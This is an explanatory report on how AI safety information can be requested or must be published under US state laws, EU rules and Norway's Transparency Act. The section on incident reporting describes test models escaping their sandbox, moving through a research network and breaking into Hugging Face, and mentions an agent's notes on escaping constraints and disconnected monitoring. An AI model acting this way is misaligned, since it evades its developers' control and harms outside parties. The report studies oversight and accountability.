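# Asking AI developers for information and requiring them to publish it: what each reveals about safety

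## Two ways to find out what an AI developer does about safety

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, test their models for dangerous abilities, add safeguards and decide when a model is ready for release. Most of the evidence about this work stays inside the company. Outsiders depend on what the developer volunteers or what a law makes it disclose. Such a law can take two forms.

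An on-demand right is a legal right to ask a company or public body a question of one's choosing. The company or body must answer or give a lawful reason for refusing. Scheduled disclosure is information on topics chosen by the lawmaker that a developer must publish or file at fixed intervals or when a specified event occurs, such as a model release.

The distinction comes from the law on government records. *Proactive Transparency*, a World Bank Institute working paper, separates reactive disclosure, where a member of the public files a request, from proactive disclosure, where a public body publishes information without one. According to the Open Government Partnership's *Proactive Disclosure Coalition* page, over 125 countries have access-to-information laws or similar provisions. These cover information held by governments and generally don't apply to private AI companies, so a lawmaker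 who wants to require a developer to disclose information usually has to create a new legal duty.

A California law and a proposed bill on copyrighted training data show how differently the two forms work. The law requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of whether their training data includes copyrighted material. A novelist who reads "yes" in such a summary still does not know whether the developer used her novel. The bill, AB 412, would let her ask the developer, which would have 30 days to search its records and send her a list of any of her registered works it had used, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026) analysis. Each further day without an answer would count as a separate violation, and she could sue for $1,000 per violation or her actual losses, whichever was greater.

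### Who controls the question and the answer

With scheduled disclosure, the lawmaker chooses one set of questions for every developer, so readers can compare companies' answers. But if the lawmaker overlooks something, developers don't have to disclose it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "specification gap" for the difference between the aim of a disclosure duty and what its wording requires companies to reveal. The paper is about training data, but a safety duty can fail in the same way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives an example from security, where outsiders cannot tell whether leading developers have measures to detect threats from their own staff. Someone with the right to request information on demand could find out with a single question, if they knew enough to think of it.

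The two methods also differ in timing. A scheduled document comes out whether or not anyone asks for it, but it may come out long after it mattered. Someone with a right to request information can ask the day after a worrying news story, but then has to wait for an answer. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services with its strictest duties for the largest platforms and search engines, lets approved researchers request internal company data. According to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) on that right, the national regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application, and the company receives the request only after that.

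Anyone can read a published document, including competitors and people looking for weaknesses to exploit, and developers write with those readers in mind. When a developer files a document with a regulator, the regulator may be its only reader. The reply to an individual request normally goes to the person who asked, so the public benefits only if that person shares it. The DSA partly addresses this problem. Researchers must commit to publishing their results free of charge, and the regulator posts an overview of each request it sends to a company.

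A company's refusal to disclose information is easier to spot when somebody has asked for it, because the company has to say no, give a reason, and perhaps defend that reason before a regulator or court. Under the DSA a company can ask the regulator to amend a request, but the European Commission does not accept commercial considerations as an automatic ground for refusal; they may only change how researchers get access. When a developer writes a scheduled document, it can leave a matter out or describe it vaguely without refusing anyone, and a reader may never notice.

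Neither asking developers for information nor requiring them to publish it guarantees that the information is true. Shen and colleagues describe an "enforcement gap" between the disclosures a law requires and the means of ensuring they are accurate. They point out that even someone with unrestricted use of a trained model can hardly confirm what its developer says about the training data. Workers or suppliers who know that a statement is wrong may have to push for checks. The same must hold for much of safety practice, since nobody can tell by using a model which tests its developer ran.

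Some reports are due only when something happens. A developer might have to report, for example, that a model caused serious harm or that someone stole its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). These incident reports are still a form of scheduled disclosure, because the lawmaker chooses what triggers them and what they must contain. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that deal with safety documents and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The weakness of incident reporting is that the developer first decides whether an event meets the legal definition, and outsiders who have never heard of the event cannot dispute that decision.

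### Asking the developer or asking a government

Government bodies may also hold copies of a developer's documents. Regulators receive incident reports and risk assessments, and some government bodies test models themselves. People can obtain this material through a freedom-of-information (FOI) request, which asks a public body for records it holds. *Open Data, Privacy, and Fair Information Principles* (2025) notes that requesters need not give a reason.

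The public body, however, answers from its files and generally has no duty to ask the developer for more. If officials never asked whether the developer skipped a test, a request about skipped tests will probably turn up nothing. The public body, rather than the developer, also decides what to release, and it has its own reasons for caution.

A freedom of information (FOI) request to the government can be worthwhile because the government's copy of a document may be fuller than the public one. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, recommend giving summaries to the public and sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. The developer xAI writes in its safety framework that it "may redact information" from its publications and may give government agencies unredacted versions. *Evaluating AI Providers'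 Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI only 25 percent for its commitment to share information with governments and other companies, because the framework repeatedly uses the word "may". Someone who requests the fuller version will probably struggle to get it, since the trade secrets and security concerns that kept a passage out of the public version are also likely grounds for refusing an FOI request.

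### Safety frameworks and model cards

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. It typically names a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, describes how capable a model would have to be to pose them, and lists the safeguards that must then be in place. No law required the early frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, two months after the White House announced voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. OpenAI and Google also adopted frameworks, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*, and in May 2024 a larger group of companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties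 nonprofit, criticized the reliance on voluntary commitments in its comments on a 2025 draft of the California report. CDT said that companies used different methods to assess the same risk, which made comparison hard, and that their willingness to keep a promise could change with their business incentives.

A model card is a document that a developer issues with a model to describe its tests, limits and safeguards. Long versions are often called system cards. A card describes one model, whereas a safety framework sets rules for all of a company's models. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the format in 2019 as a short sheet on a model's intended uses and how well it works for different groups of people. Frontier developers turned it into a much longer report that includes tests for severe risks. Publishing these reports was also voluntary.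 Google committed in 2023 to publish reports for all significant new public models, but CDT cites press coverage from March 2025 of the company breaking that commitment. CDT also found that cards can miss changes to a model, because they come out with major releases while developers increasingly ship small updates. Each update is too minor for its own card, but together they can change a model considerably. CDT suggested also requiring updated reports at regular intervals.

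Voluntary publication grew for a time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores developers on 100 indicators, found that they met an average of 37 in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. The scores reflect whether a developer discloses something on a topic, but a person worried about a particular model needs to know what the developer did.

### Six questions about safety practice

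A developer can describe almost anything as "AI safety practices". Six questions make the phrase specific. A direct answer to each would be a fact, a figure, or a yes or no, so a reader can tell whether the developer has given one.

1. Which dangerous abilities did the developer test before release, and with what results? A rating such as "low" or "medium" is a poor answer. CDT argues that independent experts need enough scientific detail to criticise and repeat the tests, and it has a case to point to: when the research group Epoch AI ran OpenAI's o3-mini model on a mathematics benchmark, its results differed substantially from the company's own.

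2. What result would stop a release? The answer is worth most if the developer gave it before testing. A company that sets the limit after seeing the score can always pass.

3. Did the developer skip any step of its safety framework for this model? If a card does not mention a test, the developer may have left it out of the card or never run it. CDT expects that developers will be more reluctant to skip tests in a rush to release if they must admit it publicly.

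4. Which incidents occurred? These include failures that the developer caught in time, because they show whether the safeguards work.

5. How does the company use its models internally before release? Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release, and a public model card may reveal little about it. Charnock and colleagues break the matter into smaller questions that an outsider could borrow: for which tasks staff use the models, whether the models run without human steering for seconds or for days, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access.

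6. What staff and computing power go to safety? Developers have commercial reasons to avoid this one. Charnock and colleagues propose a related figure, the share of a company's internal computing for running models that goes to those doing its most sensitive work, and they accept that such numbers can expose strategy to competitors and even push rivals to speed up. They suggest publishing a rough or scaled figure and giving the details to regulators.

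The list leaves out copyright, energy use and the protection of model weights against theft. Protecting weights matters a great deal for safety, but the California report treats it as a separate topic, and full public answers about it could help thieves.

### Existing and proposed rights to ask

Searches up to early December 2026 found no law, enacted or proposed, that gives the general public a right to question AI developers about safety. Norway's Transparency Act lets anyone ask the companies it covers how they deal with harm to human rights and working conditions, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for the data a company holds about them, but neither is about AI safety.

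The nearest thing is researchers' right to request data under the DSA. On August 31, 2026 the European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI's EU establishment is in Ireland, so the Irish regulator will decide which requests go to the company. Applicants for non-public data must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. Their project must concern a risk on the law's list, which includes public security, public health, elections and the well-being of minors. A study of whether ChatGPT gives dangerous biological advice might qualify. Questions about staffing or unreleased models look much harder to fit in. Researchers would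 also receive data, which may not explain why OpenAI made a decision.

It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT the right covers. The designation rests on the search function. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the function's 159.1 million EU users are only part of the chatbot's audience. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using the right on another AI product, to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites.

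Outsiders have also questioned a developer about safety at its invitation. Charnock and colleagues recount that Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, existing internal materials for a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, and answered METR's written and spoken questions. METR had no legal right to those answers, and another developer could decline to give them.

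Lawmakers in the United States have mostly proposed requiring AI developers to publish information. Under a bipartisan Senate bill, the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). In the House, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act* (2026) would have the same agency set rules for publishing information about training data and algorithms. California's AB 412 would give a right to ask for information, but only to copyright owners, and a committee held it back on August 13, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 412* page.

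The broadest proposal comes from an academic paper that predates ChatGPT. *Industrial Limitations on Academic Freedom in Computer Science* (2022) argues that qualified academics should have access to the workings of large technology companies, ideally by extending FOI law to these companies as if they were public bodies. The paper concedes that this would take new legislation and effective enforcement, which FOI law tends to lack.

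## Reading the safety documents that developers must publish

Safety frameworks and model cards began as voluntary documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, made them compulsory for the largest developers on January 1, 2026. New York has since reused much of its text in the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which is contained in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois did the same in its General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. A reader who knows what these laws require can tell whether a gap in a document is a possible breach, a lawful redaction or something the developer never had to disclose.

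### What the American laws make public

The three laws share their main definitions. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a company that trains one is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large" frontier developer. Large developers have far more obligations, and only they face fines for missing documents or false statements, though a smaller developer that publishes nothing also breaks the law.

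The documents deal only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that encourages one person to self-harm falls outside this definition, so a developer can comply fully without publishing anything about harm on that scale.

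A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website covering ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards those thresholds trigger, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of internal deployment. The developer decides what the framework says on each topic but must then comply with it. Failing to comply is itself a violation, so a company can now be fined for breaking a promise that it could once have dropped without consequence. New York requires slightly more than California on paper, because a developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California asks how it "approaches" them.

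The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It does not have to announce a change that it considers immaterial.

Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model by the time they release it. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. This contact channel is the closest these laws come to a right to get information on request, but the company has no duty to answer. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. Developers can put all of this in a model card.

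The transparency report has two limits. The law requires only summaries, so a developer need not publish the test questions, raw scores or methods that an expert would need to repeat the work. The developer also has some control over when a report is due. A substantially modified model needs a new report, but the developer explains in its own framework which modifications count as substantial. The new laws therefore don't resolve CDT's concern about small updates that add up to a large change. A model that only the company's staff use needs no public report, because deployment means making the model available to a third party.

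| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
| Framework and model reports | Public | Public | Public, with machine-readable summaries of risk assessments |
| Incident reports | State only, within 15 days | State only, within 72 hours | State only, within 72 hours |
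| Summaries of risk from internal use | State only, every three months or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | State only, every three months or on a schedule the state accepts | State only, every three months or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, with a redacted report for the public |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

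Only the state attorney general can sue for these fines. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and the share is much smaller for the leading developers. A public finding that a developer broke its own safety rules may harm it more than the fine.

New York's act was stricter in some respects before the governor negotiated an amendment. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, date the original signature to December 19, 2025 and the amendment to March 27, 2026. The amendment adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, such as requiring developers to report what they learned after an incident. Large developers must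 also file a statement of who owns them and renew it every two years.

The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but its text starts the framework and audit duties on January 1, 2028. The delay makes little practical difference for the framework, since any company large enough to be covered in Illinois will normally have published one for California already.

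### What only the state sees

Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and send summaries to the state. Officials must withhold these summaries from anyone who doesn't need to see them. The public sees only what the framework says about internal use in general, and what the company volunteers. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the public any of this before release.

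Reports of "critical safety incidents" also go only to the state, and all three laws exempt them from public-records requests. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, so a developer gains less in those states by delaying a firm conclusion. If lives are in imminent danger, all three laws require developers to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours. The states will publish yearly reports with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

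The definition of an incident turned out to be narrow. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in the one service that connected their closed test environment to the outside. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that the answers to the test might be there. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. It detected and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

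OpenAI disclosed the event, but California law did not require it to file a report. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, but the definition excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED takes that exclusion to cover OpenAI's test, though this is disputable because the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI's own staff. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that those events did not trigger the law either.

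On August 4 a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it may have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection law. Their letter relies on facts "already in the public record", quoting published accounts of an agent that left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints and of earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. The officials who would enforce a disclosure law therefore relied on OpenAI's voluntary statement and news reports.

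### The European Union's version

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the American laws because they also make developers assess and disclose risks. The European law gives the regulator more information than the American laws do, and the public less. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and to keep technical documentation, which the European Commission's AI Office can demand. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

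A code of practice spells out how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show compliance another way. Signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, and send both to the AI Office. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive material. The public will therefore often learn more about a model sold in Europe from its developer's Californian documents, though the regulator will often learn more from the European ones. The Commission can also fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which is far more than any American state can.

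### Statements about training data

Separate laws cover training data. One of them, California's AB 2013, led to the yes-or-no answer on copyright that the novelist received in the earlier example. Since January 1, 2026, it has required developers to post documentation about the data used to train any generative AI system they offer to Californians, including systems released from 2022 onwards.

Shen and colleagues use laws of this type to describe three fallacies about disclosure: the specification and enforcement gaps already mentioned, and an impact gap. The impact gap is that publishing information doesn't necessarily make developers behave better or help the public understand more, though lawmakers tend to assume it will. An accurate list of data sources may still give an artist no grounds to sue and a customer no reason to choose another product. Safety documents have the same problem.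 They help if someone with influence over the developer reads them, such as an insurer, a large customer, a journalist or an attorney general.

### Redactions and false statements

In all three states, a developer can remove passages from a published document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. No official approves redactions in advance. California and New York also don't require the developer to send the full text to the state, so an attorney general who doubts a redaction would have to obtain the full text.

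The redaction rule also covers less than it seems to, because it applies only to information that a developer removes from a document. A developer that leaves an awkward detail out of a summary from the start has no redaction to justify.

The laws also forbid every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The wording isn't limited to the required documents, so the ban should also cover blog posts and interviews. The laws exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

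That exemption does not cover the separate duty to follow the framework. If a company honestly misreads its own rules, skips a safeguard and then says that it complied, it may have a defence for the statement, but the text provides none for skipping the safeguard. The penalty depends on how serious the violation was.

Anyone can see that a framework or a model report is missing, and a patient reader can find a contradiction between the two. But usually only an insider can tell that a reported result is false or that a test never took place. SB 53 therefore protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Engineers in other jobs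 have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A victim may reveal an incident, as happened with the attack on Hugging Face, but an escape that harms no outsider leaves no victim to report it.

### How to read a framework against a model report

The most productive check an outsider can make is to compare the promises in a developer's framework with the developer's report on a particular model. This takes a few hours and requires no technical access.

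1. Find the version and date of the framework that applied on the day of the model's release, and save a copy. SB 53 does not require developers to keep old versions online, so an internet archive may be the only place to find them.

2. Compare that version with the one before it, using software that marks every difference. A material change should come with a published justification. Developers may make other changes without notice, and *Silent Revision* (2026) is a study devoted to measuring such undisclosed changes. Look again a month after the release, because the developer has 30 days to publish a material change.

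3. List the commitments that somebody could show to be broken. "We will test each new model for biological risk before release" belongs on the list. "We may consult outside experts where appropriate" does not, because no conduct would violate it. For each commitment, write down what triggers it and what the company must then do.

4. Look for each commitment in the model's report. The developer may say that it took the step, say that the step was unnecessary, or not mention it. If the report explains what a phrase in the framework means, check whether the framework supports that explanation.

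5. Note the redactions and their stated reasons, and every test that the framework calls for but whose result the report omits.

An omission from the report is a reason to write to the company through the contact channel that the law requires, though it does not prove a breach. If the company refuses or fails to answer, a complaint to the attorney general can include that.

### A worked example: GPT-5.3-Codex

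OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, used the kind of comparison just described to allege that the release had violated SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) presents both sides.

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, includes a clause that was not in the first, from 2023. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Someone listing the framework's commitments should mark every one that this clause could loosen.

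The model's report rates the risks that the framework tracks. OpenAI wrote that it was treating the model as "High" in biology and, for the first time with any model, in cybersecurity. It did not rate the model High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold in cybersecurity but applied the rating anyway. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, put it more simply in public, saying the model was the first to hit the High category.

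At least three testable commitments follow from those ratings. A model rated High in biology needs the matching safeguards against misuse, as does a model rated High in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, a High rating in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

In the report, OpenAI states that it has met two of the three commitments by putting the biology and cybersecurity safeguards in place, but this does not show whether the safeguards work. OpenAI argued that the third commitment did not apply, because the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Checking the entire framework this way would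 produce a much longer list.

OpenAI's defence works only if the framework makes autonomy a condition and the model lacks autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that the model report was meant to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This seems right as good practice, whatever a court would say. If a company can decide what a commitment means in the same document that reports on compliance with it, the commitment does little to bind the company. If the clarification amounts to a material change, SB 53 requires an amended framework and a justification.

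Autonomy is harder for an outsider to assess. OpenAI, which says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The report's introduction also counts slightly against OpenAI, because it advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks". It does not refute the company's position, since the same passage describes a user steering the model as it works. To settle the point, a reader would need the substitute tests, the scores and a threshold that OpenAI had fixed in advance.

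OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The Midas Project had found a possible breach using only published documents, which counts in favour of SB 53. But neither the group nor any other member of the public could make the attorney general act or OpenAI produce the tests. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, said the law requires little of companies, which need only adopt a safety plan of their choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary.

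### Audits of the documents and of the developers

A few organisations make such comparisons across many companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which gave xAI its low mark for sharing information, graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. Overall scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. The grades measure what a company has written down, so a careful company with a thin document will score lower than a careless one with a good document.

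Readers can use such grades to find promises to check, as the criteria on auditing show. For external review, G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, scored 90 percent because it promises yearly external audits of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic scored 75 percent because it commits to a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether those procedures reduced the risk. Microsoft scored 10 percent for remarks on the value of external review without a concrete promise. On internal audit, Microsoft led with 50 percent, ahead of G42 and Anthropic at 25 and xAI at 10. If a company committed to a yearly external audit, a reader can ask who did it and where the result is.

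The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, assesses nine leading companies twice a year in its AI Safety Index. According to KQED, a recent edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger limits. This does not by itself show a breach of SB 53, because the law allows a developer to weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. The public can then see the change and judge the reasons, which was not guaranteed when frameworks were voluntary.

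All these assessors work from outside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that this will become less acceptable as the systems grow more capable and widely used. It proposes that independent auditors verify developers' safety and security claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". It also proposes a scale of assurance levels that would tell readers what they must assume to trust a given audit. For example, an auditor who has seen only documents the company selected must assume that the company did not hold back unfavorable ones.

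An Illinois act requires large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the act's publication duties and with their own frameworks. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the outcome. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read it on the premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

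In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor of this kind could have read the autonomy tests that the Midas Project could not see. However, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and it makes the redactions, which remain even in the copy that the state receives. The audit also checks only whether the company followed its framework, so an auditor can correctly report compliance even if the framework sets its danger threshold too high.

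## Asking a company directly under Norway's Transparency Act

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project used OpenAI's documents to identify a possible breach but had no right to make the company answer questions about it. Norway's Transparency Act, in force since July 2022, requires larger companies to answer questions about human rights and working conditions. KPMG's *Evaluering av virkningene av åpenhetsloven* (2024), a study for the Norwegian government, describes this duty as unique in the world. Ola Mestad, who chaired the committee that proposed the act, called it an extension of Norway's freedom-of-information law to private business. Norway's Environmental Information Act already let people ask companies about their effects on the environment.

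The act requires companies to carry out due diligence and publish an account of it every year. Under section 6, they must also answer information requests, which are written questions about the same work.

Due diligence is a company's process for dealing with the harm it causes or is linked to. Under the act, which follows the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, a company adopts policies, identifies harms and risks, acts on them, checks whether its measures work, talks to the people affected and remedies any damage. It should put the most effort into the harms that are most severe and most likely, and a large company should do more than a small one.

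The annual account must describe the company's structure and procedures, the actual harm and significant risks it has found, what it has done about them, and the results. The board and the chief executive must sign the account, and the company must post it on its website by June 30 and update it if its risk assessments change significantly.

### Which companies must answer

A Norwegian company must comply if it exceeds two of three thresholds: NOK 70 million in sales, NOK 35 million in total assets and an average of 50 full-time employees. (A krone is worth roughly ten US cents.) Companies that Norwegian accounting law classes as public-interest entities, such as banks and listed companies, must comply whatever their size. A company's status changes only after it has met or failed the size test two years running. When parliament passed the act, the government expected it to cover about 9,000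 companies.

Foreign companies face a narrower test. According to *The Transparency Act*, a guide from the Norwegian Consumer Authority, which enforces the law, a foreign company must be liable to tax in Norway, offer goods or services there and exceed the thresholds with its Norwegian activity alone. A company that is liable under Norwegian tax rules meets the first condition even if a treaty exempts it from paying. The service can be free, so a chatbot without a subscription fee would count. But a foreign company that meets all three conditions normally has to carry out due diligence only on the part of its business domiciled in Norway.

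This leaves out much of the AI industry. A Californian developer that sells subscriptions to Norwegians over the internet, with no taxable presence in Norway, does not have to answer their requests. A Norwegian branch has to answer only if it is large enough by itself, and its answer may cover little beyond the branch. A Norwegian subsidiary is a Norwegian company, so it has the full duties once it passes the thresholds. A sales office with a few dozen staff could easily fall short of them, while a data-centre company with very few employees could qualify on high sales and assets alone.

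If a subsidiary resells its parent's model, the parent is arguably its supplier, and the subsidiary's due diligence would then extend to how the parent made the model. The authority allows subsidiaries to refer some questions to their parent company, but a company that refers a question elsewhere is still responsible for making sure the answer is adequate.

A requester can check whether a developer's Norwegian company qualifies by looking up its accounts in the public business registers at Brønnøysund and comparing two years of figures with the thresholds. The authority also suggests asking the company. There is no sign so far that anyone has used the act on an AI developer. *Evaluering av åpenhetsloven* (2025), the evaluation of the act by Norway's Ministry of Children and Families, names no AI developer among the companies covered or questioned.

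It may be better to ask a Norwegian company that uses the AI product. Banks, insurers and large retailers clearly come under the act, and the developer is their supplier. Such a company may know little about how the developer tested its model, but it has a contract with the developer and can ask. The authority's guidance says that if a company refers a requester to another company that is outside the act, the referring company should handle the dialogue itself and make sure that the requester gets an adequate answer.

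### What a person may ask and when the answer is due

Anyone in any country may send a request, anonymously and without giving a reason. The Norwegian Consumer Authority's *Processing information requests* requires only that the question be in writing, and says the company must accept it through any channel, including a letter handed in at a shop. The person may ask about the company's work in general or about a particular product or service. The company must give an adequate and comprehensible written reply, which may be in Norwegian even if the question was in English.

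An adequate answer addresses the question and is precise enough for the public to check the company's due diligence. The company can point to its annual account or another public document if the answer is there, but often it won't be, because a person may ask for more than the account must contain.

If a request concerns a harm that the company has never mapped, the company must as a rule investigate before it answers, unless that would take disproportionate effort. If it has mapped the harm and rated it a low risk, it may explain why it gave the matter low priority. The duty to investigate goes further than FOI law usually does, and it could matter a great deal for AI because "We have not looked into that" would usually be an incomplete answer.

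The company must answer within a reasonable time, and no later than three weeks after receiving the request. If the amount or type of information makes that disproportionately burdensome, it can take up to two months from receipt, but it must give notice of the delay, explain the reason and say when it will answer.

### When a company may refuse

The act allows four grounds for refusal, and the Norwegian Consumer Authority tells companies to read the first two narrowly.

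- The request is too unclear to identify what the person wants. The company should first try to clarify it with the requester.
- The request is clearly unreasonable, for example because it is malicious or would impose an excessive burden. The company has to weigh its workload against the public interest in transparency.
- The answer would reveal someone's personal affairs, such as their health or political affiliation.
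- The answer would reveal technical methods or business matters that are important to keep secret for competitive reasons.

Companies also generally don't have to release material that is classified under Norway's Security Act or protected by copyright. The authority says they can't use the protection against self-incrimination to refuse an answer that would expose their own violations.

AI developers would probably rely most on the fourth ground. It covers production methods, analyses and strategies, and a developer could describe almost any safety test in those terms. But the ground applies only if disclosure could cause a financial loss or reduce profit, and the company must still give whatever it can without revealing the secret. A developer might be allowed to withhold the questions in a biological-weapons test, for example, but still have to say whether it ran one.

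If a company knows of actual harm to fundamental human rights, the right to information applies despite the four grounds for refusal. The authority treats a company as aware of the harm if the requester describes it in the request. Even then, the authority requires disclosure of confidential information only in special cases, since a company can usually explain what happened without it. Much of AI safety concerns harm that has not yet occurred, so a company can still invoke the trade-secret ground for those questions.

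A company that refuses a request must state the legal basis for refusing and tell the requester about the right to fuller reasons, the deadline for demanding them and the authority's role. The requester has three weeks from receiving the refusal to demand fuller reasons, and the company has three weeks from receiving the demand to give them in writing.

Requests for lists of suppliers have had little success. KPMG recounts three cases in which journalists or a civil-society organisation complained about companies' answers, at least two of them over supplier information. The authority found no breach in any of them. In another case, a journalist asked the bank Nordea in June 2023 for a full list of its subcontractors for banking services. Nordea refused to name them, partly because the names could help hackers. The authority gave the complaint low priority, and the Market Council, which hears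 appeals against the authority's decisions, did not overturn that decision. An AI developer could make the same security argument about its contractors. However, the authority accepts that a company may have to name a supplier if the request is specific, concerns a particular harm and would otherwise get an answer that nobody can check.

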